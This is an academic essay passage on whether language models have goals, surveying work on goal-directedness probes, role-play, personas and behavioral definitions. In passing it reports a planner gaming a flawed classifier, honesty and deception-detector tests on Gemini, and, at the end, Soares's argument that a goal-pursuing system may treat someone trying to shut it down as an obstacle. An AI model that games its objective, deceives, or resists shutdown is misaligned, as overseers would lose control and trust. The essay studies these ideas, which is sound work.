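Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness. They started with small artificial worlds in which a policy specifies one action for each state. They made some policies at random. For others, they invented a random reward function and computed a policy that maximizes it. They then defined a policy's goal-directedness as

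G = P(policy | made by maximizing a reward) / P(policy | made at random).

There are too many reward functions to calculate this directly. But if half of the policies come from each source, Bayes' rule gives

G = p / (1 − p),

where p is the probability that a given policy came from the reward-maximizing half. A classifier can learn to estimate p from examples. A policy with p = 0.8 gets G = 4, while p = 0.5 gives G = 1. Xu and Rivera also compared ordinary reward functions with sparse ones, in which only a few states or moves earn a significant reward, because maximizing a sparse reward should require looking further ahead.

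For language models, they replaced the sparse reward with a sparse loss. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on math problems, with some learning from every token and others from one random token in each text. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their activations, then tested it on copies fine-tuned on different math problems. It rated the one-token copies most likely to be sparsely trained, copies trained on ten tokens per text less likely, and copies trained on every token least likely.

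The classifier can therefore recognize a trace that a training method leaves in a model, even when the training data change. This is weak evidence that the trace has anything to do with goals. In the small worlds, a sparse reward may be many moves away, so earning it takes a series of well-chosen actions. A language model trained with a sparse loss doesn't have to plan such a series, because it still only predicts tokens in existing text. The classifier might be detecting how much the fine-tuning changed the model. Xu and Rivera warned that it might have picked up on general features of the fine-tuning process.

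Xu and Rivera also tested their classifiers in a simpler setting, a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers, and the classifiers failed one of the checks. Xu and Rivera took trained policies and altered 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy leaves the taxi where it is.

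To train a better classifier, researchers would need examples of systems they already knew were goal-directed. Xu and Rivera labeled their examples by how they had produced them, and acknowledged that it is hard to establish whether such labels are correct. Their definition of goal-directedness also comes from the intentional stance, since it depends on how well a policy fits the assumption that it maximizes some reward. Even a perfect classifier of this type would only estimate a behavioral property from internal evidence. That could be very useful, especially if it worked before a system did anything dangerous, but it would not support Block's side of the argument.

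Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard attribute this to multiple realizability, the idea that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. But their networks only sorted points into classes, and their probes were trained on weights, whereas most work on language models uses activations, so the experiment is a poor guide to what researchers might find in a large model. It does show that a probe can miss a difference that testing the networks on the two tasks would make obvious.

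They also argue that a goal may depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow. If so, studying the mouse's brain without its surroundings would not reveal that it was searching for cheese.

### Why internal findings need behavior

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers cannot identify mental states from internal evidence without observing behavior in many contexts. If a probe finds a state that is active whenever a model treats a statement as true, that state could be a belief. It could also be what philosophers call acceptance, in which someone relies on a statement for some purpose without necessarily believing it, as a defense lawyer may rely on a client's innocence. Both states affect what the model writes, and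 both have to be fairly consistent. We tell the two apart in people by changing the evidence or the practical stakes and seeing what happens. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance.

Desires raise the same difficulty. On one account that Friedman and Duede discuss, a system desires something if it has enough of the typical features of desire, such as acting to bring it about and paying attention to relevant information. A probe might detect some of these features, but researchers could also give the model a choice and see what it does. Friedman and Duede suspect that perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out whether it has desires.

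They also discuss research on how models write rhyming couplets. Some internal features that influence the last word of the second line can be active well before the model writes it. In one example, the model has apparently settled on "hat", but "cat" still affects what it writes. Iwan Williams took this as evidence that the model lacks the commitment involved in a human intention. The activations fit that interpretation, but they also fit Friedman and Duede's reply that people often keep a Plan B in mind, and that it can affect how they carry out Plan A.

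In their general argument, Friedman and Duede draw on a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Someone has to notice that birds fly before asking how feathers help. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend first varying the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation, then forming hypotheses about the internals.

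Dennett recommended the same order. But Friedman and Duede largely set aside whether models have mental states, and their argument is compatible with the internal-structure view, just as a virus causes an illness even though doctors had to observe patients to learn what it does.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope (2024) went further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, denying that a system has an inner goal beyond its patterns of behavior. They were criticizing an argument that training would probably produce AI systems with hidden motives. They defined goal realism as the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental. In the version they attacked, a system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, so changing the contents would immediately redirect the engine. On the opposing view, goal reductionism, a system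 learns many rules of thumb that are active in particular contexts, and talk of goals is a way to categorize the resulting behavior. Belrose later described the attack on goal realism as a fallback that readers didn't need if they accepted the essay's main objection.

Belrose and Pope doubted that training creates goal slots, partly because such a design would be inefficient. An engine that can serve any goal has to store information that is useless for its current goal, and it can't use shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts.

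Belrose and Pope also described a system that does contain an explicit objective. A hospital's planner generates N plans for an operation with a language model, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. This system seems to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. When N is small, the plan it picks depends largely on what the language model tends to suggest. When N is enormous, the planner finds plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope concluded that even a very powerful search guided by a simple inner objective doesn't necessarily make the whole system pursue that objective coherently.

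The example is a good reason not to name an inner objective after what its designers hoped it would measure. It also shows why the inner objective matters for predicting behavior. Someone who had seen only the sensible plans that the planner chose when N was small would expect more sensible plans, while someone who knew that it picks the plan with the lowest score, and knew the classifier's flaws, could predict the endless cleaning.

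Belrose and Pope also discuss Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies, so natural selection cannot favor one aim over the other. Fodor treated this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that the frog has one definite aim. An experimenter could still toss the frog a black pellet, but on their view we would only learn more about how it behaves, because there is no further fact about its aim to discover.

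### Where the predictions differ

Goal reductionists expect that if the training data show the pursuit of some goal, a model that has learned the data well will behave as if it were pursuing a similar goal. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that data can show conflicting patterns, and that nobody yet knows which will prevail in unfamiliar situations. If a system instead has an internal goal and a general ability to pursue it, it should also find ways to achieve the goal that the data never showed, and the same goal should explain its behavior in very different situations.

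An experiment on the bicycle buyer could test for a goal slot. Suppose researchers found an internal state that was active when the buyer bargained for a low price, and replaced it with one that was active when a seller bargained for a high price. If the state were the contents of a goal slot, the buyer should now work just as skillfully to raise the price. It might refuse the free lock, or mention a rival customer who would pay more. If the buyer relied on separate rules of thumb, it might raise its opening offer but still complain about the tires. Success in one situation would not be enough, since the change might have altered only the rule for that situation. The researchers would have to test many sales tactics, including strange ones.

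The result may differ across a model's goals. A coding agent might have something close to a goal slot for the task in its prompt, but only loose habits in everything else. No such experiment could settle the disagreement over Block's machine, because both sides already agree on what it would do and how.

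## The view that the goals belong to characters, not the model

Suppose the language model writes both sides of the bicycle sale. The buyer tries to get the price down, the seller tries to keep it up, and the same weights compute every line. A reader can predict each character's lines from that character's goal, but attributing either goal to the model fits only half of the transcript. On the character view, the model produces characters that people can describe as having goals, but has no goals itself.

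Readers of a detective novel similarly predict what the murderer will do next by asking what he wants. They are often right, but nobody attributes his goals to the book. We can therefore predict a text very well by attributing goals to a character, without showing that whatever produced the text has any goals. The character view also explains why a model's goals seem to change so easily. If a new prompt produces a new character, the buyer can be stingy in one conversation and generous in the next.

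### Simulators and models of agents

The best-known version of this view comes from *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 by an author writing under the name janus. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes the view as holding that a base model is an engine that can generate a vast range of characters, or "simulacra", to suit the context. One prompt might produce a knowledgeable physician and another a Shakespearean villain. The characters are short-lived, and the engine is very unlike a person.

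Three months later, Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explained why training on text might have this result. People usually write in order to achieve something, so a document reflects its author's beliefs and desires. In Andreas's simplified picture, an author with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I to communicate something, and then writes a text U. The probability of a text is then

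p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I),

where the sum runs over all the beliefs, desires and intentions that an author might have. The training data contain only U. Still, a model can predict the rest of a document better if it works out from the beginning what sort of author is writing. Very few people believe that rutabagas are sentient, but to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else such a person would believe.

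Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed the statements on list A, a third believed those on list B, and a third believed everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles consisted of ten statements by one author, and nothing in the data identified the author. A small neural network learned to predict the articles and then generated new ones. 31 percent of the new articles fit an A author, 33 percent fit a B author, and the other 36 percent fit only an author who believed both lists.

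A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token of an article. That may be about the best accuracy possible. If the lists are equally long and have no statements in common, an author who believes both will take the first five statements from a single list one time in 16, so even a perfect reader would misjudge about one article in 48. When Andreas started the network in its average state for A articles, it produced A-type text 89 percent of the time.

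The network's articles contradict one another, so Andreas concluded that the network as a whole is not an agent trying to communicate anything, although it can imitate authors who are. Radford and colleagues found something similar with real text when they trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favorable, and they could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value. The unit represents a reviewer's opinion of a product, and it would be odd to say that the network itself holds that opinion.

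These results complicate the search for goals inside a model. An internal state that corresponded to wanting a low price might be the model's representation of what the buyer wants, much like a novelist's notes on a character. However, Andreas also argued that such states influence the text as an author's own intentions would. Some people who hold the internal-structure view could accept that influence as enough for a goal, at least while the state lasts.

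### When talk of goals is harmless and when it misleads

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, regards everyday uses of the intentional stance as harmless, such as when people say that their phone thinks they are in the car park or that the mail server won't talk to the network. Such talk is shorthand for details that the speaker doesn't know or care about, and nobody takes it literally. It becomes misleading when people also expect everything else that accompanies beliefs and desires in humans.

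In Shanahan's example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. Bob understands that Alice will hear his answer, has some idea of what she wants to know, and can consult a map if she doubts him. Alice then asks a simple program built on a language model, and it gives the same answer. The program adds her question to a hidden script that introduces a clever AI agent and shows it answering a few questions, and the model continues the script. Alice can casually say that the program knew the answer, but she would be wrong to conclude that it was trying to inform her, because nothing in it represents her as a person who will read the reply.

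Shanahan thought that the model always does the same thing, which is to produce likely continuations of text. It completes a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong" and a sentence about where Frodo returned with "the Shire". The first is fact and the second is fiction, which matters to readers but doesn't change the calculation. By this standard, "the buyer wants a low price" is harmless for guessing the next offer, but it would mislead a seller who concluded that the model would rather keep the money or would still resent a dirty trick tomorrow.

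Shanahan distinguished the bare model from the whole system, which includes the surrounding software. He thought it made sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs, but he argued that a simple chatbot has none because it cannot check its words against anything outside the conversation. This argument applies much less to a present-day coding agent, which runs its code and rewrites it if the tests fail. He also held that the mechanisms inside a bare model cannot be sensitive to truth, since the model only captures which words are likely to follow which. That seems too strong, since the network trained on Othello moves, for example, accurately tracked the board.

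### Role-play and make-believe

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role, so that people could use ordinary words for the role without applying them to the model. They also argued that, unlike a human actor, a model keeps a range of characters open rather than committing to one, and the conversation gradually narrows the range. They compared this to the game of 20 Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot taking the first part need not have chosen any object. It can give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and many objects remain possible until the game ends.

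A human buyer might privately decide to pay no more than $300, but a buyer played by a model may have no limit until the haggling reaches one. One could check by restarting the conversation from the same point a hundred times. If the final prices ranged from $260 to $390, the conversation up to that point had not fixed the buyer's limit. Some models do settle certain things in advance, though. In an example from Beckmann and Butlin, Claude planned to end a rhyming line with "rabbit" before it began writing the line. A model that writes private notes before it replies could also record a $300 limit there.

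*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) compares using a chatbot to playing a game of make-believe. On this view, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, but users imagine that it means something. Objects can play a part in such games whatever their makers intended, so an actor playing Brutus can stab Caesar with a banana. People can also learn real facts through pretense. For example, someone can learn where Crotone is by being told that it is on the arch of the Italian boot. Similarly, a user who imagines that the buyer wants a low price could work out what the program is likely to write next.

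Mallory's main example is ELIZA, an early chatbot that worked from stored responses. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was disturbed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He thought that ordinary people were falling into delusion. Mallory disagrees about the secretary, because she could imagine that she was talking to a therapist while knowing that she wasn't. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, and meant the account to cover only the chatbots that existed at the time.

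Fictionalism describes what users do, but it doesn't explain why the pretense predicts a model's behavior so well. Picturing Italy as a boot helps people locate Crotone because Italy really is shaped like one. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, raises a similar objection to the view that models merely play roles. An improvising actor's character sounds angry because the actor intends to portray anger. If a language model has no intentions, something else must keep its characters consistent.

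One possible answer is that the model stitches together patterns from human writing. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The comparison suits base models, which tend to wander from one voice to another, better than present-day assistants, which keep to one character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents. This consistency doesn't prove that there is an actor, since a computer simulation keeps a storm consistent without intending to. But people who hold the character view still have to explain, in terms of the model itself, how it keeps track of a character's goals.

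Shevlin places the role-play view between two others. One is that talk of a model's mental states is both false and inappropriate. The other, which Shevlin finds more promising, is that models may be minimal agents with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. A person can combine the minimal-agent view with the role-play view, because some mental states depend more than others on how a system works inside. Nausea probably requires something like a stomach and a nervous system, so a chatbot that complains of nausea is only playing a part. Desires depend much more on how a system behaves.

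Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine business in its offices, and the model wrote that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. If we attribute that intention to the model, we can predict only more text of the same sort, whereas we could predict which orders it places by attributing to it a desire to keep the machine stocked.

### Players and their characters

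An interpretationist can reply to the character view that if attributing a goal to the buyer predicts the buyer's lines better than any rival description, then something has that goal. Keeling and Street (2026) argue in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that, if interpretationism is right, what has the goal is plausibly the character.

They start with a case in which characters have no goals of their own. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons. She plays the Ruthless Queen, and he plays Cadenza the Bard, who follows the Queen everywhere and answers every question with a speech about the meaning of life. One can predict the game equally well by attributing desires to the Queen and the Bard or by assuming that Roberta and Callum want to play these characters and enjoy themselves. The second description requires two minds instead of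 four, and it still works if Callum interrupts the game to complain that the Queen would never do that.

The language model would be in Roberta's position only if it had a stable psychology apart from the character. Keeling and Street doubt that it has one. Several models may contribute to a single conversation, and an assistant's model writes much as a base model does outside the usual dialogue format. They think it is simpler to suppose that the character has a mind and the model doesn't.

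They also deny that the character exists only in the user's imagination. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball and calls it Wilson. If his brother joined him on the island, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wanted, because the ball does nothing that could correct them. But if two people wrongly expect a chatbot to refuse a request, both will see it comply and change their minds.

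The volleyball shows that people can discover a pattern in a chatbot's behavior, but the pattern need not involve goals. Two people could just as easily test and correct the description "it is continuing the scene the way such scenes usually go". The argument about players also gives less support for goals in the bicycle buyer than in a chatbot's usual character. If a user asks an assistant to play the buyer and later tells it to stop, it will normally stop and may offer advice on haggling. "The assistant wants to play a stingy buyer well" predicts both the haggling and the stopping. By Keeling and Street's reasoning, the assistant is then like Roberta, and the buyer has no more of a mind than the Ruthless Queen.

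### What could have the goal

Chalmers argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model itself because it is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently from one conversation to another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one machine processes many conversations at once and successive replies in a conversation may come from New York, Texas and California. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* retells his comparison of the virtual entity to an Amazon shopping cart. The cart also runs on machines in different places, but it is real enough that people can put things in it and find them there later.

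To identify what has the goals, Goldstein and Lederman look for something whose behavior can be predicted well by a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. They choose the model as it runs in a particular conversation, and suggest that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to achieve any goals given in the prompt. They add that one should not divide the system too finely. Without that condition, one could invent a new agent every time the behavior changed. Any transcript would then fit a series of perfectly consistent agents, some lasting for a single line, which would be as uninformative as the utility function that rewards a system for doing whatever it does.

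The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript connects the steps of a conversation, which is too little to sustain a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also stores numbers for each token it processes, which later steps use. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier tokens. Some of these carry information that isn't in the text, such as the plan to end a line with "rabbit". If a different model takes over halfway through the line, it must compute its own numbers from the transcript and may choose another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin would therefore say that a new individual has taken over, while on Chalmers's view the same thread continues.

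Birch could reply that the original model can rebuild its stored numbers from the transcript, so the text and the weights together already contain everything. But an experiment by Beckmann and Butlin shows that changing those numbers can change how a model describes itself, even when the text stays the same. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and each time it said it was a "ghost in the machine". They then altered only the stored numbers for its own earlier replies, pushing them toward its usual assistant character, and it called itself a language model all ten times. This was a small, preliminary test on one model.

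The result also supports another candidate, the persona. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable, recognizable profile of dispositions, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They cite research by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and recorded the models' activations. In one model, four directions in the activations accounted for 70 percent of the variation among roles. In all three, the main direction separated roles close to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, from roles such as ghost and demon. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. For writing a phishing email, this direction is weakly active when the model is in its assistant persona and strongly active when it is in an "evil" one, so it apparently tracks the current persona's preference.

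One could count each of a persona's appearances in a conversation as a separate bearer of goals, or treat all its appearances in the same model as one bearer. The table shows whether the same bearer would still exist after a given change.

| Bearer | A new conversation begins | Another model takes over | The persona changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| One model in one conversation | No | No | Yes |
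| A conversation thread | No | Yes | Yes |
| A persona in one conversation | No | No | No |
| A persona across conversations | Yes, if it returns | No | No |

Whatever has a goal can still exist after the goal is gone. Suppose someone deletes the bicycle conversation and starts another with a prompt that asks for a generous buyer. The weights still exist, but getting a low price was probably never their goal, since they produced the seller's lines equally well. If the goal belonged to the conversation, it ended when the conversation was deleted. A stingy buyer is probably too superficial a role to count as a persona, so on the persona view the goal belonged to the assistant playing the part. The assistant returns in the new conversation and is still inclined to do what the prompt asks, which now makes it generous.

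An interpretationist can attribute goals to different bearers for different purposes. Someone who wants to predict the buyer's next offer should look at the conversation. A company that plans to run a thousand negotiating agents needs to know about the persona or the weights. Two people who disagree about whether "the model" wants a low price may both be right, if one means the conversation and the other means the weights.

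### When a new situation becomes a new role

Researchers test a goal attribution by changing the situation and checking whether the attribution still predicts what happens. This assumes that the same entity has the goal before and after the change. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is hard to ensure because a language model's apparent beliefs shift with the context much more than a person's do, and because a model may treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role.

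One example from Smith and colleagues comes from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty. In the prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and nobody else knows about a recent incident there. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. Under MASK's rules, the answer is dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because it seems to have been writing a story. When they gave Gemini prompts like this one and then told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always identified itself correctly.

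Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. This time it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so Gemini was not just obeying its instructions stubbornly. Smith and colleagues think that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed what it believed about itself, in which case it was mistaken, not lying, when it said "I am Qwen".

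Researchers can work out a hungry animal's beliefs because they know it wants food, but they don't know a model's desires in advance. It is also hard to check a model's words against its actions, as people often do to catch a liar, because in a plain conversation the model only produces words.

If the buyer writes "I can't go above $250" and later agrees to $300, it may have been bluffing or may have changed its mind, or the model may have been writing a scene in which a buyer bluffs. The same uncertainty affects the test in which the seller adds $5 to the price for every question. Such a strange rule might lead the model to write a comic sketch instead of a serious negotiation, and the new replies would then be weak evidence of what the original buyer wanted. Researchers can reduce this risk by using plausible situations, describing each one in several ways, and checking whether the same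 attribution predicts the replies to all of them.

Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be better to study than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. If an agent tells a seller its limit is $250 but authorizes a payment of $300, that is much better evidence of a bluff than the statement alone. But they warn that behavior in realistic settings is often at least as hard to interpret, because it has many more possible explanations.

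## What stays in dispute under a shared behavioral definition

Observers can agree that an agent has a goal if its behavior can be predicted by attributing that goal to it, and still disagree about whether an agent that names a limit of $250 and then pays $300 wants a low price. They may disagree about which other descriptions the goal must predict better than, or about how the agent will behave next week, when it has a longer task or a new prompt.

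### Better than which description, and for whom?

Shah's relatives predict their laptops best by attributing goals to them, but they have no reason to fear the laptops. If a system has goals whenever attributing them predicts its behavior better than any other description a particular person can use, then a laptop has goals for Shah's relatives but not for the technician who repairs it.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah distinguished two things people may mean when they say that a goal is the best way to predict a system. They may mean that the goal predicts poorly but they know too little to have a better model, or that it predicts what the system does in new situations very accurately. A warning about what a powerful AI would do needs the accurate kind of prediction. Someone who talks about goals only for lack of a better model should be very unsure what the system would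 do in extreme situations.

One of Shah's examples is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. A spectator could predict many of its moves by assuming it wanted to win. Someone who knew it had learned by playing against itself could also guess it had never met certain tricks, such as standing still to become invisible, and would handle them badly. This better description keeps the goal and adds how the program was trained.

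The researcher whose proposal prompted the laptop objection replied that a mouse has goals too, and nobody concludes that mice are dangerous. In this view, a system is dangerous when the best model of it is a powerful optimizer. That avoids the absurd conclusion about laptops, but it doesn't settle whose model counts as best. For a language model, the serious alternatives to describing it as having a goal are other short descriptions, and people disagree about how good those are.

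Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every verdict about agency depends on choices an observer makes beforehand. The observer must decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what it takes for the system to be the source of its own actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. They mention Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which one could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, one could count the file in which an agent's scaffold stores its instructions as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings.

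Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That seems too strong for people who share Dennett's test, because they already count a goal as meaningful when it predicts well. Abel and colleagues also suggest that one could choose a frame by its predictive power. But Dennett's test doesn't specify which competing descriptions to compare.

### Bennett's condition

Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, accepts a goal explanation only if no single mechanical generalization covers the same behavior. This condition doesn't depend on what the observer knows. The thermostat fails this condition because "The thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees" covers exactly the same events as "its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70". Bennett concludes that the goal explanation of the thermostat is false, however convenient it may be.

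An animal looking for food, by contrast, runs, climbs, digs, swims or keeps still in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. Chemistry could explain each movement separately, but Bennett thought it very unlikely that one mechanism covers all these episodes and no others. The description "It wants food" does group them, and it supports predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow".

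A chameleon catching a fly with its tongue also seems to be pursuing a goal. Bennett expected that if a simple mechanism turned out to link the fly's position to the direction of the tongue, thoughtful people would decide that the chameleon had not been acting on thoughts and wants. He thought a goal explanation gets better by degrees as the number of mechanisms behind the behavior increases.

Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that scientists could deprive an animal of its desires by discovering how it works. Bennett answered that the existence of a single mechanism matters, whether or not anyone knows about it. On this view, the relatives' ignorance makes no difference to whether the laptop has goals. Likewise, the fact that nobody understands a language model doesn't establish that it has goals.

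Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still want to catch them. Bennett replied that this depends on what triggers the movement. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, there is little reason to say the creature wants to catch flies. But if it makes the same movement in response to many different clues, it can satisfy the condition. The reply matters for language models, which only produce text, but do so in response to a very wide variety of prompts.

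Applying the condition requires asking what the episodes have in common. Suppose the bicycle buyer adds ten dollars to its last offer whenever the seller writes a number. The seller's messages then share a feature that anyone can find in the text, and a mechanical rule covers the buyer's replies. Now suppose the buyer ignores the story about unpaid rent, asks for the $15 lock for free, and offers to collect the bicycle tonight when the seller mentions a rival customer. If these replies share only a tendency to keep the price down, "it wants a low price" accounts for them in a way that the mechanical rule cannot.

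### Does "it continues text plausibly" predict anything?

Bennett was asking for a mechanism that covers only the behavior in question. A skeptic could answer that the network is a single mechanism behind all the buyer's replies, because it computes the probability of every token. But it also produces the seller's lines, cake recipes and computer code, so it is too general, just as firing neurons would be too general a mechanism for a hungry animal's behavior. "It continues scenes of haggling plausibly" is a better candidate because it is specific to haggling.

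Several recent papers argue that calling a model a next-token predictor explains very little about it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses whether models have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. A model that learned to predict the next token might have this ability in a general form, or it might only match superficial patterns. Its training is compatible with both, so knowing how it was trained doesn't show how well the ability will hold up. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes a similar point about its own experiments, in which three differently trained models behaved differently even though all three predict tokens. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism but is misleading as a complete account, because a model connected to tools can choose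 actions and respond to their results.

Yet the description has led to definite predictions that proved correct. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13 percent when it was unlikely. It reversed a list of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was not.

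The type of cipher mattered as well. Shifting each letter by 13 places is over a hundred times more common on the internet than shifting by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher. Given the same sentence in the 12-place cipher, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Someone who assumed only that GPT-4 wanted to decode the message would not have predicted such a fluent mistake.

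A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the text was likely. Companies have since released far more capable models, so the size of these effects may have changed a great deal. The results still show that the description has content. They support a description of GPT-4's errors, which one can combine with a goal, as in "it tries to decode the message but slips toward likely sentences".

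In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) thinks that the design stance predicts too little. We know that engineers trained a chatbot to converse, so we can expect a suitable reply, but we can't tell which one. He compares this to a chatbot trained on a language we don't understand. Its replies might all be suitable, but we couldn't predict any of them. When Frankish asked ChatGPT about Balzac, it answered that the novelist had married in Berdychiv. It then denied that Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day and told an imaginary fan where to go to see where the wedding took place. Frankish argues that we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv.

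We could also predict them by assuming that ChatGPT repeats what biographies contain and draws the obvious conclusions. A mistake would be more revealing. In another of Frankish's trials, ChatGPT said that the wedding took place in Paris. If it then sent the fan to Paris, we could have predicted this from the belief but not from the biographies.

Frankish attributes millions of beliefs to such chatbots but only one basic desire, which is to play the "chat game" of giving cooperative replies. He thinks it would be much less useful to say they want to predict the next word, because one would also have to attribute very detailed beliefs about sequences of words to them. He thinks we should attribute a richer set of desires to people because what they say fits with so much else that they do. This argument for stopping at one desire is weaker for an agent that pays sellers and runs tests, since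 its actions can also fit or contradict its words.

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "plausibly". A plausible reply could be one that a small model of written haggling would rate as likely, which makes the description exact enough to test against "it wants a low price". Or it could be whatever a sensible reader would expect this buyer to write next. But that reader would have to ask what the buyer wants, so the description would rely on the goal it was supposed to replace. A skeptic who uses this second definition can accommodate almost any reply, but has not offered an alternative to attributing a goal.

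### Long tasks and lasting goals

A goal attribution that works better than its rivals may still fail when circumstances change. Commenting on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* in 2021, Shah imagined a system whose behavior so far had been easy to predict from a goal. None of that behavior involved human extinction, so he asked why anyone should trust a prediction, based on the same goal, that the system will cause extinction. The post's author answered that one can also require an attribution to work in unfamiliar situations, but that explaining why it would do so takes further assumptions about how the system works. Shah agreed.

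Shah had earlier compared two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One searches through the ways the game could go and chooses the best move, while the other looks up its move in a table. The table is easy to build, because the nine squares can be filled in at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways. The programs play identically, so assuming that a program wants to win predicts the moves of both equally well. If the rules then change so that three in a row loses, that assumption no longer works for the program with the table, which will lose to almost anyone, while the program that searches will still play perfectly.

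In November 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave a reason to expect lasting goals. Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted AI agents would admit their mistake. Soares answered that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and that he considered the two facts more or less the same.

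He used "wants" in what he called the behaviorist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Paraphrasing Eliezer Yudkowsky, he said nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

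Soares argued that a long task in a complicated world keeps running into unforeseen problems, and that a system cannot prepare for all of them in advance. A biologist who tried to plan every follow-up to every possible experimental result would have to think through an impossibly large decision tree, including countless results that never occur. So the system has to deal with obstacles as they arise and keep returning to the same target, which is wanting in the behaviorist sense. If each obstacle sent it after something new, it would rarely finish.

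Soares separately claimed that the target need not be the one the developers trained or asked the system to pursue, though he admitted giving even less argument for this. If the target is different, a person who tries to shut the system down is just another obstacle.

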